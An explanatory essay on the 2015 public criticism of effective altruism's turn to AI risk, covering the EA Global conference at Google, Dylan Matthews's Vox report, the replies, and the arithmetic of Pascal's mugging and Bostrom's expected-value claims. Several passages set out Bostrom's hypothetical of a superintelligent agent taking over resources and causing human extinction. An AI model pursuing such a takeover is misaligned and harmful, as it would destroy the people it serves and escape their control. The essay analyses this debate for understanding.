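# Press and intellectual criticism of effective altruism's turn to AI risk in 2015, and the replies

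## What was effective altruism in 2015, and what happened at the conference at Google?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. It took shape in the late 2000s among philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Outsiders knew it mainly for urging people in rich countries to give more, and to choose charities that help the very poor at the lowest cost. In the summer and autumn of 2015 it drew its first wide public criticism. Some critics thought it ignored politics. Others were troubled that a growing number of its members ranked AI risk at or near the top of the world's problems. AI risk is the possibility that very capable AI systems cause a catastrophe, possibly as severe as human extinction.

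### The organisations

The best-known figure on the Oxford side was William MacAskill, a 28-year-old lecturer in philosophy. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her review of his book *Doing Good Better* for the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan traced the Oxford side's origins to a promise he and his friend Toby Ord made as graduate students to give away whatever they earned above £20,000 and £18,000 a year respectively. Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, asks others to pledge at least 10 per cent of their future income. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill set up in 2011 and which is named after the number of hours in a working life, advises people on which careers do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, houses both organisations.

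In America, two people from the hedge-fund business had founded GiveWell, which researches the cheapest proven ways of reducing extreme poverty and recommends charities that use them. GiveWell also ran the Open Philanthropy Project jointly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The project covered a wider range of causes, and HuffPost's preview of the conference, *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*, gave criminal justice reform, factory farming and science funding as examples.

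### How effective altruists compare options

The basic tool is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 10 lives, while another has a one-in-ten chance of saving 200 and otherwise saves nobody. The second has an expected value of 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0 = 20 lives, so it is the better bet, even though it will probably fail.

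MacAskill used the same method with an Oxford student who was wondering whether to go into politics. Historically, people like her had about a one-in-thirty chance of becoming an MP. He combined those odds with a cautious estimate of the resources an average MP controls and got an expected value of £8 million, which implies a value of about £240 million if she won a seat. He thought that was enough to justify trying.

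Reasoning on the margin means asking what one more unit of money or work adds. Doctors in a rich country save many lives, but one extra doctor there saves few, because the others already cover most of the life-saving work. MacAskill estimates that an extra doctor in a very poor country adds about a hundred times as much. Reasoning counterfactually means asking what would have happened anyway. If a doctor saves the equivalent of 300 lives over 40 years in a poor country, somebody else would probably have saved most of them had she turned the job down. If she had instead gone into finance and given $50,000 a year over the same 40 years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-treated bed nets, she would have saved around 580 people whom nobody else would have saved, at MacAskill's figure of $3,400 per life.

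That is the argument for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. It depends heavily on a guess about who would otherwise have filled the job. MacAskill had once argued that a banker need not worry about the harm banking does, since another banker would otherwise do the same harm. Srinivasan reported that by 2015 he and 80,000 Hours had backed away from this argument, conceding that a person who goes into banking may well increase the number of bankers.

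None of these tools settles which problem to work on. Effective altruists call a broad problem, such as global poverty, farm animal suffering or AI risk, a cause. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism described choosing between causes as half of the enterprise, and finding the best charity or job within a cause as the other half. Staff at GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project looked for causes that were "important, tractable and relatively uncrowded". *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the phrase to help explain how a computer-science institute came to be at a charity conference. MIRI, a small non-profit that worked on the mathematics of keeping advanced AI safe, was the usual example when people argued about AI in 2015. Few others were working on the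 problem then, which counted in favour of AI risk as a cause by the "uncrowded" test.

### Existential risk and the argument of *Superintelligence*

The movement took up AI as an existential risk. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term, defined such a risk as one that would "permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential". Extinction is the clearest example. It would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, so reducing its probability can have a very large expected value.

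Bostrom set out the case about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A clear short account from the time is GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a preliminary overview that came out in the month of the conference. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. People may build machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. In surveys that GiveWell cited, many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to this happening within 10 to 40 years.
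2. The move from there to AI much more intelligent than any human could be very quick.
3. The result could be an extremely powerful agent, meaning a system that picks its actions by how well their likely consequences score against a goal.
4. If that goal conflicts with human interests, the agent could bring about human extinction.

Bostrom uses two cartoon examples to show that the fourth step doesn't need a malicious machine. In one, an AI has the final goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. In the other, an AI running a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then large parts of the universe into paperclips. Each machine pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it, and neither has misunderstood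 what people want. They take over so much because more matter and energy help with almost any goal.

GiveWell called the argument "highly speculative" and listed ways it might fail. The world might first be changed by narrower AI that can't plan strategically or influence people, or by AI tools that answer questions but do not act as agents. Progress past the human level might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. GiveWell still favoured preparing, because it considered the risks plausible and the stakes extremely large. It had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing, among senior computer scientists and elsewhere, and found them mostly unconvincing.

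The idea had also become much more respectable in the months before the conference. Conn (2015), in a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, recalled that few AI researchers were worried about safety when 2015 began. In January the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking for research on making AI beneficial, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million for such research. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015) also mentions the first workshops on AI safety at the main academic AI conferences. It is debatable how much the letter proves, since GiveWell itself was unsure how far the signatories thought they were endorsing worries about loss of control, which was only one of many issues in the accompanying research agenda.

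### EA Global 2015

EA Global 2015 ran from 31 July to 2 August at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California. It was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, with Tyler Alterman as its president. Smaller meetings followed in August in Oxford, with around 300 participants, and Melbourne, with around 100. An attendee writing for HuffPost counted over 400 people at Google, out of more than 800 applicants. About a fifth of those at Google came from outside the United States. A forerunner in 2013, held at a house in California, had 60 attendees. The organisers of the 2015 conference chose people in equal parts from the core of the movement, its looser affiliates and newcomers.

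Google was a deliberate choice of venue. Alterman told HuffPost before the event that he believed the company had more effective altruists than any other, and the preview described the movement as having many people from technology, science and analytical fields. Dylan Matthews's report for Vox, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), quoted Cat Lavigne, one of the organisers, telling the room that everyone in it was "trying really hard to figure out how to save the world".

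Jeff Kaufman, who spoke at the conference, later indexed its sessions in *EA Global Videos* (2015), which has about thirty entries. Three are mainly about existential risk or AI. They are a talk by Bostrom on "astronomical stakes", the panel on superintelligence, and a session on how to make a difference to existential risk. A session on global poverty had three speakers, including Michael Faye of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in East Africa. Animal advocacy also had three speakers. Other sessions covered policy change, careers, rationality, biology and the psychology of altruism. Roughly half the entries were about the movement itself, including its organisations, funding, local chapters and dealings with the press. Matthews was on the press panel.

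Kaufman's own talk, which he published as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), is worth some attention because it contains an objection to AI work from inside the movement. He was a late substitute who thought he was joining a panel, and he wrote the talk in the two hours before he gave it. He began with prices. Britain's health service will pay up to about $50,000 for a year of healthy life, and the US Environmental Protection Agency will accept costs of up to $9.1 million to prevent one death. GiveWell's very rough figures for poor countries were $75 for a healthy year through deworming and $2,300 for a life through bed nets. (That is a good deal lower than MacAskill's $3,400, which gives an idea of how soft these numbers were.)

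Comparing poverty with rival causes, Kaufman granted that very few people were working on AI risk, which counted in its favour, but the lack of feedback bothered him. Researchers might theorise that a safe AI needs certain properties and that certain theorems would help to secure them. They might then prove the theorems and win the respect of mathematicians, but if they had been wrong about which mathematics mattered, "there's no way for us to find out". A charity that hands out bed nets can at least run an experiment. His objection about feedback applies even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is high. In *Revisiting Why Global Poverty* (2022), Kaufman wrote that he was unhappy with how he had treated existential risk.

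### The panel on AI

AI got more of the weekend's attention than a count of sessions suggests, because of Musk. MIRI's *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) had announced him as the keynote speaker, and the HuffPost attendee called his panel the "centerpiece event". The organisers scheduled nothing else at the same time, and they opened an overflow room, which filled until there was only standing room.

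The panel met on 1 August, right after a talk on evidence-based giving by Jacquelline Fuller, the head of Google's philanthropic arm. Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, moderated. Musk and Bostrom were joined by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading textbook on AI, and Nate Soares, who had just taken over as head of MIRI. Dewey had asked for questions in advance in *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI*. One person asked whether AI safety research was shorter of money or researchers, and so whether to earn to give or retrain. Another asked why nobody talked more about regulating, delaying or stopping AI development. A third, who doubted there would be a sudden leap, asked why an AI that merely equalled the world's AI researchers would make super-fast progress when they had not.

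Kaufman marked the panel's recording as missing, and the surviving accounts of the discussion come from people who were there or who asked the speakers afterwards. According to the HuffPost attendee, Musk said that AI researchers were racing to create superintelligence without wondering what would happen if they succeeded. He called AI the biggest existential risk he could see "by a fairly significant margin", and said it was coming much faster than people realised. Russell closed by saying that just as medicine is by its nature about healing patients, AI research ought to be about building systems that benefit the human race, and not merely smart machines.

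Bostrom's remark that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk caused the most trouble. Matthews and others seem to have understood him to mean that AI was a long shot as a cause. When MIRI later asked, Bostrom said he had meant that any particular person in the audience was unlikely to save the world, not that catastrophe was unlikely. He compared the work to volunteering in a presidential election campaign. The remark was easy to misunderstand, and the HuffPost attendee, who loved the conference, also told readers that AI safety research could do enormous good "even if the actual chance of catastrophe is low".

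Matthews, who admired much of the movement, went home worried, and his report set off the public argument.

### The order of the texts

- July 2015: *Boston Review*, an American magazine of politics and ideas, publishes a forum on effective altruism, with a lead essay by the philosopher Peter Singer and responses from other writers.
- 10 August: Matthews's report appears in Vox.
- August: the first replies follow. Ryan Carey, an effective altruist, answers within two days, and on 12 August so does the blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). Hutchinson and her colleague reply for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and MIRI on 28 August.
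- September: the *London Review of Books* publishes Srinivasan's review, and Alexander responds with "Beware Systemic Change".
- 15 December: Robert Wiblin, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, publishes two posts in answer to critics.

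## What did the Vox report say about the conference?

Dylan Matthews was sympathetic to effective altruism when he wrote about the conference. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, Matthews (2022) said that he had known of the movement since 2013 and found it hard to write about dispassionately. In 2015 he was a correspondent for Vox, and he had studied social and political philosophy at Harvard. Slate Star Codex praised his articles on animal rights. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (Carey, 2015), one of the earliest replies, said that about half of Carey's favourite journalism on effective altruism was by Matthews.

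He also knew the argument about AI, having interviewed Bostrom about *Superintelligence* in August 2014. *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all* (Matthews, 2014) explained the book's case fairly, apart from a joke about the *Terminator* films. It included Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably become "goal-driven actors in their own right" rather than remain tools. Matthews still had doubts a year later, despite having heard the best-known version of the argument from its author.

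### What Matthews saw and heard

Matthews opens the report by praising effective altruism as a powerful idea that had "already saved lives". He credits GiveWell with pushing philanthropy towards evidence and away from personal whim. He also calls effective altruists "remarkably forward-thinking on factory farming" and likes that they take animal suffering seriously without sanctimony. One hopeful sign he cites from the conference is the work of the Humane League, which used the movement's principles to seek better treatment for farm animals.

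He complained that the movement was "very white, very male" and dominated by tech workers. He called the panel with Musk and Bostrom the "most hyped event" of the weekend. Several people told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" next to the danger from AI. He pressed attendees on what would follow if the chance of reducing that danger was tiny. They usually answered that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of success would beat fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) might live in the future if humanity survived.

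Another conference attendee, commenting under Carey's reply, gave some independent support for that last report. He wrote that "people definitely used this reasoning" with him too, though he hadn't minded and warned against generalising from his own experience. So at least two people heard the argument, but nobody seems to have counted how many attendees believed it. MIRI, which many of these attendees would presumably have wanted to fund, rejected the argument outright.

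Other statements in the report are impressions, which are harder to check. Matthews wrote that existential risk "dominated" the talk at the conference, and that the "vehemence" with which people put AI above other causes worried him most. Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) disputed "dominated" because few sessions on the programme dealt with such risks. But its author had not attended, and a programme is poor evidence of what people said between sessions or how vehemently they said it.

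### Four doubts about AI

Matthews suspected that the computer scientists had talked one another into believing that computer science was the best way to save the world. He also thought the numbers in the case for AI work were "literally just made up", and that the reasoning could justify almost anything. For example, a wizard might say that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a spell. By the same reasoning, you should pay him if enough future lives are at stake, even though you are almost certain he is lying. Philosophers call this puzzle Pascal's mugging.

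His doubts about AI itself took up only a paragraph, as Carey pointed out. They deserve more space because they concern the steps of Bostrom's argument and don't depend on tiny probabilities.

Matthews was unsure whether human-level AI was possible. Carey answered with surveys in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of it arriving by some date between 2035 and 2050. A commenter objected that such predictions had been wildly wrong before, and linked to a study on MIRI's own website. Carey agreed that the forecasts were unreliable but said there was not much better to go on. He thought a fair reading was that human-level AI would arrive sometime between the 2010s and a few centuries later. That is a reasonable answer to someone who doubts that AI will ever come, but it is less useful to a donor deciding what to fund this year, because the problem could be twenty years away or two hundred.

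He also questioned whether intelligence would be enough to give a computer power over people. "Intelligence is exactly what has always given humans dominion over animals", Carey replied, and he listed things that software could already do: trading algorithms made money, academics hacked into hardware, and drone software controlled weapons. The comparison with animals is weaker than it seems, because a lone human in a forest has no dominion over anything. People came to rule other species through numbers, cooperation and knowledge built up over thousands of years. The examples are better, although people had given the trading programs and drones their powers. A machine that could do all of these things by itself would not need to defeat humanity in an open fight. In the comments, Carey said that an AI better than people at computer security, trading, persuasion and handling military hardware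 would have significant power, and that odds below one in a hundred could not be right.

A very capable AI might simply remain a tool that answers questions and does as it is told. Bostrom had already addressed this possibility in Matthews's interview from the year before. Carey gave a different answer, that an extremely powerful tool would let one person "wield power over all others", which would itself be dangerous and would still call for research. This is a good point, but it concerns a machine controlled by the wrong person, whereas Bostrom worried about a machine that nobody controls. Proving theorems about the goals of an independent agent might do little about the danger Carey describes. GiveWell had listed tool-like AI among the ways Bostrom's argument could fail, and Carey's reply does not rule that out.

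Matthews's last doubt was about what it would mean for a machine to be "friendly". Carey's reply was weakest here. He said that the question had interested MIRI's researchers before and would probably come up again once they had made progress on the underlying mathematics. The discussion below his post tended to support Matthews. One commenter asked why a strict utilitarian, who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, should object to an AI that wiped out humanity and put happier machines in its place. Another answered that values written into an AI could be impossible to change afterwards, so it was wise to be careful. A third wanted to keep humanity around in case some other moral theory turned out to be right, and somebody replied that a powerful enough AI could always recreate humanity later. The commenters took AI risk seriously, or at least enjoyed arguing about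 it, but they didn't agree on what a good outcome would be. Their disagreement can be seen as a reason to do the research, though it also suggests that the research still had a long way to go.

Carey's more general complaint was that even if all these doubts were granted, they made the danger uncertain, not astronomically unlikely. He seems to be right about that. Someone who gave even odds to each of the first three questions, and treated them as independent, would get a one in eight chance that powerful AI was possible, could take control and would act as an agent. That is far higher than the probability in the wizard example. But it is only the chance that the danger is real, and it doesn't show how much a $1,000 donation would reduce that danger.

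### People who do not exist yet

Matthews also noted that the case for AI work gives future people the same weight as people alive now. Carey replied that the case would hold even if future people had much less weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had argued only that a future person's weight must be within some reasonable factor of a present person's. If each of the next dozen generations is as large as ours and counts for a tenth as much, together they count for 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 times as much as everyone alive now. Any further generations would add to that.

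The sum is correct, but it assumes that never existing would be a loss to future people, which many people reject. Someone who rejects this can still believe that the people of 2300 will matter fully if they exist, but has no reason to accept even the one-tenth. Carey also had a simpler argument, which was that a disaster that killed everyone alive would be terrible whatever one thinks about later generations, and that few academics were studying how to compare such disasters.

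According to Freethought Blogs' *Effective Altruism* (2020), Matthews also complained that the reasoning led towards the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for an awkward result of adding up wellbeing across people, in which a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living comes out better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Carey did not address this complaint.

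### Could the research make things worse?

One of Matthews's objections would apply even if Bostrom were right about everything. He wrote that it was hard to think of ways to tackle the problem "other than doing more AI research", which might itself bring the catastrophe closer. A Freethought Blogs post raised the same concern five years later, describing a "crazy notion" that money for AI research carried a small chance of making the problem worse.

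Carey replied that much of the work wasn't AI research in that sense. Some people were trying to win over researchers and inform politicians. Others worked on strategy, or on forecasting how the technology would develop. Those who did technical work had for years wanted safety to advance faster than raw capability. He cited a recent talk in which Stuart Russell, who had been on the panel, argued for less work on fine-tuning deep neural networks and more on what Carey called reverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches how people behave and infers what they want. Carey said that even if Russell had chosen the wrong method, it would be odd if every one of these approaches made a catastrophe more likely.

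This rebuts the claim that safety work must defeat itself. But Matthews had said only that it might, and the reply answers that less completely. A machine that is better at working out what people want is safer, but it is also a better product, so safety and capability are not always easy to separate. Telling politicians and billionaires that AI may soon be the most powerful technology in history could also make some of them want to build it. Carey's list shows that there were other things to do besides ordinary AI research. Whether they would delay the danger or hasten it depended on how people would react, and in August 2015 nobody had much evidence on that.

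A commenter asked, more basically, for a reason to think that anyone could change the outcome. Carey called this the harder question. He pointed to MIRI's theoretical results on cooperation and decision-making, the millions that the Future of Life Institute had attracted, Bostrom's book, and meetings with senior officials in Britain and Germany. He admitted that none of it "yet shows the path to friendly AI", but said the field was young and gaining momentum. Another commenter said this was why he would not put AI safety research ahead of all other causes. Kaufman had raised a similar objection at the conference, that researchers could not find out whether their work was helping.

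### Meta-charity and the people it recruits

Carey's reply was almost entirely about AI. One commenter agreed with him that Matthews had no knock-down argument, but doubted that Matthews had meant to offer one. The commenter pointed out that the article was mainly about the movement as a whole, and had also covered the lack of diversity, the enthusiasm for meta-charity, and how some people who worked on existential risk treated those who worked on poverty. A second commenter, the attendee who had heard the small-probability argument himself, thought Carey gave Matthews too little credit. Carey had asked whether Matthews realised that MIRI disowned Pascal's mugging, but Matthews had said that people at the conference relied on it, not that MIRI did.

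A meta-charity promotes or evaluates other charities, or recruits donors for them, instead of helping beneficiaries directly. If a group spends $1 on recruiting, and the new donors buy bed nets with $5 they would otherwise have spent on themselves, that dollar does five times as much as a dollar spent directly on nets. But if the new donors give their $5 to more recruiting, the money does good only if someone eventually buys nets. Matthews wrote that "ultimately you have to stop being meta", or the result is a movement that is "really good at expanding itself" and not necessarily good at helping people. He can't have objected to all meta-charity, since GiveWell, which he had just praised, is a meta-charity on this definition. He was concerned about how much of it there should be, and whether anyone would notice when there was too much.

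A movement that wants to grow has to attract people unlike its current members, and Matthews thought that the focus on AI would make this harder by tying effective altruism to technology and computer science, which are among the whitest and most male fields. He also thought that the movement's narrow membership had helped produce the "AI obsession", so each problem would make the other worse. He wrote that effective altruism was a useful framework for choosing a career or a charity, but that it could not replace the movements in which marginalised people seek their own liberation, and that it had to admit this if it wanted more women and people of colour to join. The Centre for Effective Altruism, in *Effective altruism is a big tent*, conceded "some truth" in his remark that the movement was self-congratulatory.

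Some attendees agreed with him warmly. *Pattern-matching*, a blog post by an organiser of the Seattle group who attended the conference, called the passage on diversity undeniably true. The same blog describes a Seattle meeting where almost half the people were women and several were Latino or Asian, but everyone except the organiser was a programmer. Registration for the conference cost $400, although there were scholarships, and the organiser often had $3 in the bank in the days before payday. At least in Seattle, occupation and income seem to have narrowed the group more than sex did.

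*Pattern-matching* also complicates what Matthews said in two ways. First, its author, the Seattle organiser, arrived at Google thinking there was very little chance that AI was an existential risk, and left thinking the risk was real, though still less likely to kill everyone than climate change, nuclear war or a pandemic. The talk about AI that put Matthews off had therefore persuaded someone from outside technology, though not enough to give money. Second, Matthews feared that the movement was too fond of expanding itself, but the organiser met people who opposed expanding it quickly, or even at all, because newcomers would dilute an exceptional pool of talent. The organiser called that elitism. It is nearly the opposite of the fault Matthews found, and would do at least as much to keep the membership narrow.

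### How other outlets retold the story

The Vox report had been shared thousands of times on social media by the time Carey replied to it, and the philanthropy press covered it within a day. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), published on 11 August, was a fairly full one-minute summary. It covered the white, male and technical membership, the panel with Musk, and the people promoting meta-charity, some of whom were concerned that the movement was doing little to reach other groups. It also included the report's mention of the Humane League as a sign of hope. On 12 August NextBillion, a website about business and development, reprinted the opening of the Vox report, including its praise.

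Other accounts kept much less of the Vox report. Philanthropy Daily (2015) said that "high level techies" at the conference thought studying AI would save more lives than fighting poverty. It quoted only one passage, in which Matthews explains how a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh preventing the genocide of a billion people, and left out his objection to that reasoning. The first commenter protested that the movement's money went overwhelmingly to global poverty.

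Boing Boing (2015) treated the story humorously, with an "AI uprising" and a closing line from *Terminator*, though it said effective altruists still seemed to be doing plenty of good work on other problems. It quoted the longer calculation that leads up to the same passage. About 108 billion people have ever lived, but the total could reach 3 quadrillion if humanity lasts another 50 million years. Everyone up to 2015 would then make up only 0.0036 per cent of all humans ever. The Acton Institute, a religious think tank, also quoted these figures in *How Eschatology Affects Effective Altruism*.

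The big numbers unsurprisingly spread furthest, as they were the strangest thing in the article and needed the least explanation. Readers who saw only the numbers learned that some clever people held a bizarre belief about the future, but not that Matthews had asked four sensible questions about AI or that he admired much of what the movement did. Vox's subtitle did not help, because it referred to "battling malevolent artificial intelligence", and Bostrom's paperclip machine is not malevolent.

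*My expected value is bigger than yours*, a 2021 blog post, repeated the wizard and the warning about meta-charity. Matthews had written of a movement that might not be good at helping people, and the blogger added "or other animals" in brackets.

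## Does the case for AI safety research depend on tiny chances of enormous gains?

The figure of 10⁵² future lives, which attendees quoted to Matthews at the conference, comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom estimated that if people one day travel between the stars and run human minds on computers, the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. He was the first of several people to make arithmetic mistakes when using this number. The better arguments for AI safety research don't depend on it.

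### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom did not ask his readers to believe the estimate. He gave it "a mere 1 per cent chance of being correct", and then considered a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The sum goes like this:

- Expected future lives: 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰.
- The cut in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰.
- Expected lives saved: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

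Bostrom wrote that such a cut would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives, which is lower than his own result of 10³⁰ by a factor of ten billion. In *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader of the paper asked other forum users what had gone wrong. One of them checked the calculation and also got 10³⁰, and another joked about "a minor factor of ten billion".

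The slip weakens Bostrom's own case, so nobody can accuse him of cheating. An error by a factor of ten billion would wreck most calculations, but this one reaches the same conclusion either way, which suggests that the conclusion depends little on the numbers. In 2015 Vox, the *London Review of Books* and The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, all repeated the hundred-billion comparison, and apparently nobody checked the multiplication.

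Vox and Srinivasan both misstated the size of Bostrom's cut in risk. Written as a percentage, it has 17 zeros between the decimal point and the 1. Vox, in the passage that Boing Boing reprinted, has 16, which makes the cut ten times too big, and Srinivasan has 18, which makes it ten times too small. Vox also rewrote "a hundred billion times as much" as "100 billion more lives", which shrank the claimed benefit about a billionfold. None of these errors helps or hurts anyone's argument.

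Bostrom's paper also contains an estimate that leaves out space travel and software minds, which the philosopher David Thorstad quotes at the start of his critique, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. It puts the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save at least 10⁸ lives in expectation. Here Bostrom's comparison, a hundred times a million lives, is exactly right. One in a hundred million is a small chance, but it is a trillion times larger than 10⁻²⁰.

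### The mugger and the wizard

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the post that gave the problem its name, describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers too big for ordinary exponents. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. The number in the threat has one more arrow and is incomparably bigger. You would surely be almost certain that the stranger was lying, but the probability you gave the threat could not plausibly be small enough to offset the number of deaths, so the expected loss from keeping your five dollars is enormous.

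Yudkowsky worried mostly about how an AI would respond to the mugger, because it might lack the instinct that makes a person dismiss the threat. The usual ways of making Occam's razor precise give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Adding an arrow to the notation for the number of victims barely lengthens the description but increases the number enormously, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky considered a few fixes and called one of them, penalising hypotheses that would take a vast amount of computation, a hack. He wrote that he had no satisfactory answer, and that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger.

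*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the puzzle into a dialogue and removes the absurdly large numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued for betting on God. He promises that if Pascal hands over the 10 livres in his wallet, he will come back tomorrow with ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly answers that he is much less likely to get 20,000 livres than 100, because he doubts the mugger has that much money.

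The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. At those odds the offer is worth an expected 100 happy days, a net gain of 99. Pascal hands over the wallet because he can find no flaw in the mathematics. When the mugger was offering livres, Pascal had lowered the probability as the offer rose. His mistake this time, if it was one, was to name a single probability that covered every promise "however extravagantly generous".

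Matthews's wizard is this mugger with the survival of humanity in place of happy days. Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, quotes the passage in which Matthews gives the wizard a 10⁻¹⁷ per cent chance of telling the truth and calculates that the $10 would save 10³² lives in expectation. (At the probability he printed, it should be 10³³.) The comparison is fair for the conference-goers who had told him that almost any chance would be enough. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later paper by the philosopher Balfour, a similar mugger uses real research on existential risk to exploit a descendant of Pascal's.

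Matthews also objected that the argument requires too much precision. If $1,000 given to MIRI cuts the probability that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, the gift saves 10⁻¹⁷ × 10⁵² = 10³⁵ lives. If it cuts the probability by only 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves 10⁻¹³ of a life, and the money would be better spent on almost anything else. At MacAskill's price, $1,000 spent on bed nets would save about 0.3 of a life. Matthews wrote that "for the argument to work" someone would have to understand the risks well enough to say which figure is right, and he had no faith that anyone did.

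Nobody has to decide between the two figures. If you give each a probability of one half, your overall estimate is ½ × 10⁻¹⁷ + ½ × 10⁻⁶⁵, which is almost exactly 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. That halves the expected benefit, to 5 × 10³⁴ lives. If you were 99.9999 per cent sure of the smaller number, you would still expect to save 10²⁹. In the comments below *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Carey made the general point that a probability distribution over probabilities "collapses" into a single one. An attendee who had defended Matthews replied that this depends on where the bottom of the reasonable range lies, and that the error bars were large. They were, but the average over a range like this depends almost entirely on the top end.

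This argument answers the objection as Matthews stated it, but it would also answer any doubts about the wizard. If you think there is even a one-in-a-million chance that his odds of being honest are as high as 10⁻¹⁷, by the same reasoning you would have to give him $10.

### "Stop Adding Zeroes"

Scott Alexander, replying on Slate Star Codex, took a different line, which was that 10⁻⁶⁵ is not a number anyone should use for a charity's chance of success. He asked readers to imagine that a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence when a string of unlikely events prevents him. Alexander gave each a probability, the first three of them per second:

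| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A tornado sucks the researcher into the air | 10⁻¹² |
| A meteorite strikes him | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Terrorists blow him up | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders are the candidates in the 2016 election | 10⁻⁴ |
| The election ends in a tie | 10⁻² |
| He wins the same lottery twice in a row | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| All of these | 10⁻⁶⁵ |

The exponents in the tornado story do add up to 65, which gives a probability of 10⁻⁶⁵. Alexander read Matthews's smaller number as 10⁻⁶⁶ and said the story was therefore ten times more likely than a useful donation. But Matthews's own product, 10⁻¹³ lives, implies 10⁻⁶⁵, so the two are equally likely, though the joke still works.

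The one in 10,000 in the fourth row was probably much too low, since Trump won the Republican nomination the next summer and Sanders came second in the Democratic race. But if Alexander was wrong by a factor of 1,000, his total only rises to 10⁻⁶². He thought invented numbers are useful because a conclusion can survive large errors in them, and took an example from 80,000 Hours' comparison of doctors with donors. A typical doctor adds about 4 years of healthy life per year of work, while donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary to the best charities would add about 300. The 4 is a rough guess, but even if it were fifty times too low, the donation would still add more, at 300 years to the doctor's 200.

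Alexander also wrote that "nothing is ever 10^-66", which isn't quite true, since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. His argument needs only the narrower claim that nobody could be confident enough to give such a low probability to something as loosely described as "this research helps". That claim seems right, and it is enough to refute Matthews's smaller number.

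A charity's chance of preventing catastrophe could be well above the chance of a man being struck by a tornado, a meteorite and a bomb in the same second, and still be only 10⁻³⁰. At 10⁻³⁰, only the 10⁵² future lives make the donation attractive, so the donor is in the same position as the mugger's victim. The wizard also passes Alexander's test, since he is surely at least as likely to be honest as the man is to be struck by all three, if the test applies to him as it does to MIRI. Alexander wrote that you have to stretch your own credulity to find numbers for which Bostrom's argument fails. That's true, and it is why people are suspicious of the argument.

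The reply also omits that a donation's value depends on how much it changes the probability of catastrophe. A single event with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁵ needs a string of coincidences like the tornado and the meteorite, but two ordinary probabilities can differ by 10⁻⁶⁵ or by zero. For example, a donation with a one-in-a-million chance of helping and a one-in-a-million chance of doing equal harm has an expected value of zero, though neither probability is absurdly small.

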